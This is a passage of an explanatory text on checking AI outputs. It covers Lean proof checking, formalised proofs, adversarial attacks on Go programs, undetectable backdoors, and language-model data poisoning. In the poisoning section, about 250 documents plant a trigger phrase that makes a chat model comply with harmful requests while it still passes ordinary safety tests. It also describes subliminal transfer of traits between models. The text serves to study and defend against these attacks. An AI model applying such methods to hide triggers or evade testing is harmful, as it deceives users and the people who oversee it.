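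m = k + k

A proof must therefore supply a k and a reason why the equation holds. If an agent supplies k = n, the kernel puts this into the equation, finds n + n on both sides, and accepts the proof. If the agent supplies k = n + 1, the two sides don't match and the kernel rejects the proof.

Longer proofs consist of many such steps. To use a theorem of the form "if A, then B", the author has to supply a proof of A, and the kernel checks that it proves exactly A. Every step leads back to earlier theorems and finally to a few axioms. The kernel never has to find a proof, so it can be short enough for people to examine.

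The kernel's result is the same whether the agent found k by calculation, from memory or by luck. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) writes of AI models in *Prediction*, "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense," because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The same approach had already worked with people. After the mathematician Peter Scholze admitted to small lingering doubts about one of his theorems, a team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, according to slides from Lean (2026).

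A proof checker keeps errors from accumulating over a long chain of theorems. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each were right with probability 0.99 and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be less than 1 in 10¹²⁸. With a checker, agents that succeed once in ten attempts can prove them all in about 295,000 attempts. Unreliable agents then need more time and money, but they don't make the result less certain.

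This certainty depends on the kernel. In summer 2026 a kernel bug briefly let through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture (that the halving-and-tripling loop always reaches 1), according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. Such bugs are more dangerous with AI agents than with mathematicians, because a team of agents that submits huge numbers of attempts and keeps whatever passes is very effective at finding loopholes.

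One defence against kernel bugs is to run a proof through several kernels written in different languages. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Knight and Leveson's results are a reason not to treat these versions as fully independent. But a kernel is small and has an exact specification, and a false proof would have to exploit the same bug in every version.

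Mathematicians now have little choice but to rely on such checks. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for anyone to read. The day after the announcement, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the code through the checker and had full confidence in the proof.

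### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap that a reviewer's question had exposed in an earlier version. The proof is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier work. Translating it into Lean means writing out everything human readers take for granted, and mathematicians had expected this to take years.

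In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days. Anthropic says several early attempts failed. In those attempts, the agents had some success at first but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. A proof checker can reject a wrong step, but it can't show an agent which step to try next or whether another agent has already proved the same thing.

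The project succeeded after the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab built with outside collaborators (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me keeps a graph of theorem statements that links each theorem to those its proof uses. If theorem C follows from A and B, one agent can prove C assuming A and B, while two others work on A and B. Prove2Me stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up checking. It also keeps a plain-language description of each statement so that agents can find and reuse the statement.

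The statement of a theorem is an exact specification, which FlexOlmo's experts lack. An agent can therefore build on theorem A without reading its proof, and anyone can replace the proof with a shorter one without affecting the theorems that depend on it.

The only human guidance was occasional instructions from the researcher Tianyi Peng, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, and the finished proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the final version contains none of these placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

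People did not have to read the 13 million lines, but they did need to know that the final statement was really Fermat's theorem. A separate program compared it with the statement already in Mathlib and found that they matched. A wrong definition of some intermediate concept could not have invalidated this result, because the kernel checks every step from the axioms to the final statement. Such a mistake would only have made the proof harder to complete.

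Three months later, a team of 1,000 agents using the newer model Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof in 30 hours, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). The newer model probably explains part of the speed-up, but the agents could hardly have shared the work so well if each had needed to judge whether the others' results were right.

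Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that the result shows what formalisation can now do but teaches us nothing about mathematics. Mathematicians already accepted Wiles's proof, so the work made them more certain of it without adding new ideas.

### Thousands of pages of algebra

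A group is, roughly, a collection of operations that people can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups are the ones that do not break down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers do not factor into smaller numbers. The classification of finite simple groups is the theorem that every such group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

The human proof runs to as many as 15,000 pages, in hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. Few if any people have ever followed all of it. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) thought it would be hopeless for humans to formalise such a long proof, but suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. They expected it to suit AI because its arguments are elementary compared with the machinery behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

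AI agents have since formalised a work about half as long, the Stacks Project, an online reference on algebra and geometry that mathematicians have been extending since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math announced the computer-checked version in November 2026. The company's agents turned about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of Lean code.

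The staff had not been sure this would work, because the theorems build on one another and every connection had to stay intact. They set up a loose hierarchy but did not tell every agent what to do. The agents found tasks for themselves and worked on them in parallel.

Definitions need more care in mathematics of this kind than in the proof of Fermat's theorem, whose statement uses only whole numbers and powers. To state the classification, someone has to define all the families and all 26 exceptions. If one definition were so loose that every simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of it. In a reference work, other people will use the definitions to state new theorems, so an error in one can affect those theorems too.

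### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Programs can have exact specifications too. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, presented proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. Experts had proved software correct before, but slowly. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

The project started from fuzz tests, which many libraries already had. A fuzz test feeds a function a huge number of generated inputs and checks for crashes. This often finds bugs but can never cover every input. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements that the program cannot crash on any input within certain limits, and then wrote the proofs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, reports a total of 239 entry points, the places where other programs call a library.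 The proof checker Rocq checked the results, so developers did not have to review every line by hand.

When a library had a bug, the proof could not succeed, so Claude repaired the code and proved the repaired version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, and ordinary tests had missed it for years.

The proofs cover only inputs up to a set size, so a correct proof for inputs of up to 10 megabytes could still have left that bug in place. The proofs also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on RISC-V processors, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. An engineer who uses the same library in a program with parallel threads cannot rely on them.

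### Is it the right statement?

If an engineer asks for a proven sorting program but forgets to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. No proof checker would detect the omission.

In mathematics, experts can often check the statement of a theorem even when they cannot fully follow its proof. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved part of the Yang-Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists spent two weeks on the result. They confirmed that the Lean code corresponded to the first of the problem's two parts, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language.

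This is harder for software, because a program's purpose is often not written down. Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could find 21 known bugs that each broke a rule the software was meant to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that a method based on informal correctness proofs found all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule, but only eight when the model had to work out the rule from the code. Eight could be too high, because the model may have remembered some of the older bugs from its training data. A team of agents that writes its own specifications may therefore prove many theorems about a program without proving the one its users need.

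Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application. A proof also depends on the description of the world outside the program. For one project that proved properties of a virtual processor, the Ethereum Foundation says users still have to trust, among other things, the theorem statements, the official description of the processor's instructions, and the tools that translated both the program and that description into Lean.

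### When only another model can check

Most of the work people give to agents has no exact specification. Ordinary code can check that a translated contract contains the same dates and sums as the original, but not that a liability clause has kept its meaning or that a summary includes what the reader needs to know.

Developers often use another language model to judge such results, but models share many of their errors. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, nearly all the weaker models scored too high, because wrong answers that matched the grader's were counted as correct. Models better than the grader scored too low, because they got no credit for correctly answering questions it had got wrong.

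A judge like this is still useful. Suppose it answers each question itself and accepts an agent's result only if the two answers match. If it gets half of the agent's wrong questions wrong too, and gives the same wrong answer as the agent in 60% of those cases, it accepts 30% of the agent's errors. In the chain of 100 steps at 99% reliability, this would raise the success rate from 37% to about 74%. Adding more judges would help much less than the first one did if they all tended to make the same mistakes.

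## Modules that pass their tests and still carry a defect

Language models that check one another's work can miss an error because they all learned it from the same text. Training can also leave a module with faults that even careful tests of its output are unlikely to find. Training may have produced one of many solutions that look equally good, or left out a situation that an opponent can create. Someone may have tampered with the training, or the module may have picked up another model's habits by learning from its output.

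### Equal scores, different networks

Suppose the mail filter counts sales words (x₁) and exclamation marks (x₂), and the two counts are equal in every training message. The update rule then changes both coefficients by the same amount after each message, so the difference between them never changes. One copy of the filter starts with w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = −0.4, and another starts with the values swapped. If training adds 0.3 to each coefficient, the first copy ends at 0.7 and −0.1, and the second at −0.1 and 0.7.

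On mail like the training mail, both copies compute z = 0.6 × the number of sales words, so no test on such mail can tell them apart. Then a friend sends a message with four exclamation marks and no sales words. The first copy gives it a z of −0.4 and delivers it, while the second gives it 2.8 and sends it to the spam folder.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on data of the kind it trained on. To see how much this matters in practice, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier with the same data and settings and changed only the random seed. They then tested the copies on ordinary pictures and on damaged versions of them from an existing public test set:

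| Pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

A copy's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on damaged ones. The damage was severe, and the problem depends on the type of damage, since the copies differed much less on brightness than on pixelation. But more training data did not remove the problem. Thirty copies of a larger classifier, all starting from the same pretrained coefficients, also differed by only 0.1 points on ordinary pictures but by 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

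The same team trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies gave almost equally trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar camera types but differed clearly on the fifth. Only 287 photographs came from that fifth type, but chance would not easily explain the difference. A clinic that buys a new type of camera could therefore get good results from one copy and poor results from another with the same published accuracy.

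Later work found the same problem in a running system. Of three copies of a design from the climate competition, only one crashed its simulation.

One precaution is to keep several copies of a module and compare their answers. Any two copies of the standard classifier disagreed on about a quarter of ordinary pictures of certain objects, and on half of the pictures showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning that an input is unfamiliar, but it cannot reveal a mistake that all the copies make.

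### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

An opponent can deliberately produce unfamiliar inputs, even if they rarely occur by chance. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself and combines a network with a search, much as AlphaGo Zero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could not see KataGo's coefficients, but it could predict KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network on any position.

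The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker. This one got KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and its training took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

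Even amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. Human experts learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's search limited the damage, as AlphaGo's does, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. The search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it probably repeated the network's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups. Millions of ordinary games would not have exposed the weakness either, and the 3/n bound from such games does not apply to an opponent who deliberately plays differently.

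Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, and since December 2022 had started a small share of the training games from ring positions that people set up by hand. For another, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. New attackers beat both:

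| Defended network | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, trained afresh | 512 | 81% |
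| After nine rounds | ring, trained afresh | 4,096 | 4% |

With the defences in place, the original attacker no longer won any games against the December 2023 network. More search also helped. *Beyond the Board* reports that it cut the attacker's win rate from 65% to 27%, and *Iterated adversarial training* reports a fall from 81% to 4%. But KataGo had learned to handle particular rings, not rings in general. To a human player, the new versions of the attack hardly differ from the old one and are no harder to defend against.

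The remaining defence was to change the type of network. The ring attack also works against five other strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, and *Adversarial policies in Go* points out that all of them use convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, but it lost to the same attack. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against itself gains little from exploring strategies it would never use.

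In 2026 KataGo moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. KataGo was already superhuman when it had the blind spot, so these improvements are weak evidence that the blind spot is gone. A better test would be to train a new attacker against the transformer networks.

A learned module can face such an opponent even if nobody is hostile. A robot that uses a learned cost module to search for the lowest-cost movements will tend to find movements whose cost the module underestimates. A module that is accurate on typical movements may therefore be much less accurate on the ones the search selects.

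### Backdoors that testers cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. A dishonest company could return a classifier with a **backdoor**, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key reverse the decision on any application by changing a few of its details.

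Their definition compares the results of two training procedures. The honest one returns a classifier h. The dishonest one returns a classifier h′ and a key, and with the key someone can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ such that

h′(x′) = −h′(x)

where 1 means approve and −1 means reject. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h′ from h noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The backdoor is therefore undetectable in the sense that a good code is unbreakable. Someone with unlimited computing time could still find it.

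If testers can only submit inputs and look at the answers, such a backdoor exists for every training procedure. The proof assumes, like most of modern cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The backdoor works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which h and h′ differ. But a tester who can read the coefficients might notice that the classifier contains a signature check.

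For a narrower class of networks, reading all the coefficients does not help either. These networks compute

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and leaves them fixed, so training sets only the coefficients wᵢ. A dishonest trainer uses the right data and otherwise follows the method, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can tell the difference, even with every coefficient and all the training data. They assumed that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems being hard.

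Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. It does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a language model, where training changes the weights of every layer.

A proof about a region of inputs, like those for ACAS Xu, can still rule out a backdoor in that region. If no small change to an input there can alter the network's answer, no backdoor key can either. But if a fast method could complete such a proof for every sound network of this type, it could also distinguish sound networks from tampered ones, which is infeasible by the theorem.

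The bank could also average the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of each application. This neutralises a backdoor that depends on changes much smaller than the alterations, but makes the classifier somewhat less accurate. Further training is a less dependable way to remove a backdoor, because a trainer can build a network so that ordinary training steps leave its coefficients unchanged.

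### A few hundred documents

An attacker may not need to control the training. Developers collect much of a language model's training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to supply a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, which few people could publish unnoticed.

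Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of training text that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack works. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

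The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make up

250 × 1,680 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

of the largest model's training text. As models grow, the poison becomes a smaller and smaller part of the data without becoming less effective.

Gibberish is fairly harmless, but the researchers also poisoned the later training of an existing chat model so that a phrase made it comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Without the phrase, the model still refused, so an ordinary safety test would not have revealed the defect.

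Further training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Nobody can safely extrapolate from these experiments to the largest models, since MiMo-V2.5-Pro trained on about 100 times as much text as the largest model tested. But the results give no reason to expect that size alone will protect MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through labelled training examples cannot have the cryptographic protection that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. The model has to learn the rule for recognising the attacker's signal from those examples. If it can, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the model cannot learn it either.

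The argument assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor and is trying to work out the rule behind them, not whether a backdoor exists. Defenders usually have no such examples before an attack. A developer who has kept the training data is better off, because one suspicious answer may be enough to search the data for the documents that caused it.

### A preference passed on through numbers

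Developers often train a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's preferences from data that have nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

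1. Tell a model that it loves pandas, and use it as the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue 30,000 short lists of numbers.
3. Delete everything that is not a properly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original model on these lists.
5. Train another copy, the control, on lists from the original model without the instruction about pandas.
6. Ask both copies for their favourite animal.

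*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version of this experiment with cats. The original model named cats 3.1% of the time, the control 2.9%, and the student of the teacher that favored cats 91.1%. Students also pick up their teachers' preferences for people. In one of van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, the control mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers and the student in about 78%.

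Inspecting the data would hardly have helped, since a simple classifier trained to separate the panda teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. But the effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves, the student's preference for some animals fell instead of rising, and one of the three models showed almost no effect.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting point that teacher and student share. The mail filter shows the idea. Suppose the teacher's coefficients are the student's plus a small change Δ. For an input x, their values of z differ by Δ · x, and a training step that brings the student's z closer to the teacher's changes its coefficients by

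η (Δ · x) x

The dot product of this step with Δ is η (Δ · x)², which is never negative, so the step never moves the student's coefficients away from the teacher's, whatever the input. In a large network this holds approximately, and many coefficients affect answers on many subjects. A student trained to match its teacher on lists of numbers can therefore also become more like it in its answers about pandas. If the two models started from different random values, coefficients in the same position have different functions, so the argument fails, and averaging the coefficients would fail for the same reason.

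A shared start makes the effect much stronger but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, experimented with small models that differ in known ways, and counted the training runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control:

| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
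|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting values only, with the data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Neither starting values nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

In a second family of models, the median rise was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model, and 2.5 points when both their starting values and their training text differed. Sharing starting values also mattered much less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token rather than from finished text. With this method, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, partly because the probabilities include the names of animals even where the text does not.

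In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as a fragile by-product of training with low-rank adapters. In their experiments it was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained all the coefficients. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the coefficients, so "artifact" is too strong. But Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is fragile, and this makes testing harder. One student model named wolves 50% of the time when the test began with the standard instruction used in its training, but only 13% of the time without it, compared with 9% for the original model. A buyer who tested it without the instruction would have noticed very little.

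Ordinary prose can also carry a bias between models from different companies. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work in which filters did not reliably remove such a bias, even when the people running them knew what it was. Its own method does better by comparing the suspect text with clean text written for the same task. This comparison can reveal what the bias is about, but it is much easier to make for someone who knows where the text came from.

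### What a record of origin adds

Learning opacity is a lack of explanation, and keeping records cannot remove it. But often basic facts about a module are missing too, such as which model it started from, which data its makers used, and which other models generated some of that data. A supplier can provide these facts if it records them.

Their value is easiest to see in terms of odds. An engineer who learns something new about a module should update the odds of a defect as follows:

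new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence with the defect) / (chance of it without the defect)

If modules with a well-hidden backdoor pass a test as often as clean ones, even a million passed tests don't change the odds that a module is backdoored. Suppose that 90% of clean modules come with a complete and checkable record of their training, but only 30% of backdoored ones do. Finding such a record then cuts the odds of a backdoor to a third of what they were. These percentages are invented, but the record is informative whenever the two differ.

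Engineers can also use records to decide what to test. If engineers know that the teacher flatters its users, they can check the student for flattery under the same instructions it will have in use. If a supplier retrains a module with a new seed, engineers know the old results on unfamiliar cameras no longer apply. If two modules come from the same base model, engineers know not to count their agreement as independent confirmation.

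### What suppliers must document in the European Union

The EU AI Act makes some of these records compulsory. Article 53 covers suppliers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. Suppliers must give those companies documentation that includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can become part of
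- its architecture, number of parameters and licence
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the supplier selected and cleaned them

They must keep more detailed documentation of the training and testing, which the authorities can ask to see, and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for this summary also includes a section for listing other AI models that generated training data. A buyer would need this information to look for an inherited trait.

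The Act changed in July 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide on loans or jobs. They also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger part in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The dates that matter most to people who build with other companies' models are now:

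| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for suppliers of these models |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content from systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Documentation duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
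| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The dates for high-risk systems come from Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), and the December 2026 date comes from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Once the high-risk rules apply, the maker of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and technical access the maker needs. The marks on AI-generated text may help developers notice that they have collected another model's output, but not learn what habits that model had.

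These rules have large gaps. A supplier that releases a model's weights under a free licence need not provide most of this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that further trains an existing model normally takes on a supplier's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training a student model on 10,000 lists of numbers uses far less than that, so a model could acquire a new preference without anyone having to report it under these rules.

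The summary of training content would not expose a poisoning attack either. For text from the web, it only has to list the top 10% of sites by amount of content, and a site with 250 poisoned pages would almost certainly not be among them. The Act also doesn't require suppliers to prove where their random numbers came from. In Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, those numbers are all a dishonest trainer needs to tamper with.

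Even a complete and accurate record may not reveal a defect. KataGo's developer had published the network's entire training history, but its blind spot for ring-shaped groups became known only when researchers trained a program to look for ways to beat it.

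## How far researchers can read the inside of a trained network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the trained network itself and try to identify the method its coefficients carry out. They have fully succeeded with a few tiny networks. Progress on large language models was slow until 2026, when several groups found that single units, called **neurons**, are easier to interpret than most researchers had believed.

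### Addition on a circle

One of the best-understood networks is a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that it does this by adding angles. On an ordinary clock, for example, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

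The transformer has one layer with 512 neurons. It takes two numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and scores every possible answer c. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

Its first coefficients place each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle

w × a, where w = 2πk / 113

The trained network uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If a = 60 and b = 70, their sum is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. On the circle with frequency k = 14, the number 60 is at 49/113 of a turn, because 14 × 60 = 840 = 7 × 113 + 49. Similarly, 70 is at 76/113. Adding these gives 125/113, or one full turn plus 12/113, which is the position of 17 on the same circle.

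The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles. Its middle layers combine them using the identity

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. The last coefficients then give each candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

One circle would not be enough to identify the right answer, 17. With k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 because it is 1/113 of a turn away from 17. On the other four circles, 25 scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five circles count equally, 25 totals 1.4 and 17 totals 5.

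### How the researchers confirmed it

If the network adds by rotation, the coefficients that read in the numbers should form regular waves, and they do. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies have notable size, and the later layers use five of those. Nanda and colleagues found that waves at these five frequencies can be combined to reproduce, to within 0.55%, the coefficients that turn the neurons' values into scores. The sines and cosines of the sum explain more than 90% of the variation in each quantity that these coefficients extract from the neurons.

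The researchers got stronger evidence by intervening on the network. When they removed the five frequencies, it did no better than chance. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines. The sum explained 95% of the variation in the scores, and the error on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part the sum left out had been slightly increasing the error.

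Knowing the method also explains a sudden improvement during training. The network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on other pairs until about the 10,000th pass through the data, when its accuracy on them jumped to almost 100%. By tracking the five frequencies, the researchers saw the rotation method growing steadily long before this jump. The jump came once weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the coefficients, had removed the memorised answers.

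*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that later researchers found networks that do the same task with a different method, nicknamed "pizza", and some that run several methods in parallel. So an engineer who retrains the network would have to read it again.

Researchers also need to know the right mathematics to read a network, and no comparable theory exists for a task like reading a contract. Networks that multiply on a 113-hour clock seemed to use a messy mixture of nearly all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the method of analysis. On a clock with seven hours, every number except 0 is a power of 3. The number 2 is 3², because 9 leaves 2 when divided by 7, and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are sorted by exponent instead of by size, the multiplying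 network's coefficients become as clean as the adding network's, because it is adding exponents. Park similarly argues that people could decode the original network only because they recognised its mathematics.

### A neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1, a network that Google built in 2014, recognizes images, a task with no known formula. Researchers study its neurons by looking at the pictures that activate each one most strongly. In 2020 a team including Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata described a neuron that responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*). Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

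The leading explanation was **superposition**. A network must represent more concepts than it has neurons, but any one picture contains only a few of them, so unrelated concepts can share neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent five concepts. The network can give each concept a direction in the plane of the two neurons' values, with cat at 0 degrees, car at 72, tree at 144, and so on. Later layers measure how far the values point in each direction. If the picture contains only a car, the result is 1 for the car direction, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly identifies the car.

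Each neuron looks hard to interpret by itself, although the pair works well. The first neuron, for example, responds positively to three of the five concepts. The network makes mistakes when certain concepts occur together. The arrows for cat and tree add up to an arrow of length 0.62 at 72 degrees, so the network detects a car, while cat and tree each read only 0.19.

If networks pack concepts like this, many other packings would have worked equally well, and the mixture in any one neuron reveals little. Researchers therefore tried to unpack the concepts with **sparse autoencoders**. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a layer's values by combining a few directions chosen from a large set. The directions are often easier to name than neurons, but the reconstruction loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the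 best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a language model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A direction that seemed to mean "God" could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. *Methodological disaster zone* reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark.

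### One V shape

Cammarata, now at the AI start-up Goodfire, rejected superposition in October 2026 in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. When he looked again at the pictures that activate the cat-and-car neuron, he saw that they share a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

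"V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it correctly predicts the response to pool tables, although it fits cat legs less obviously.

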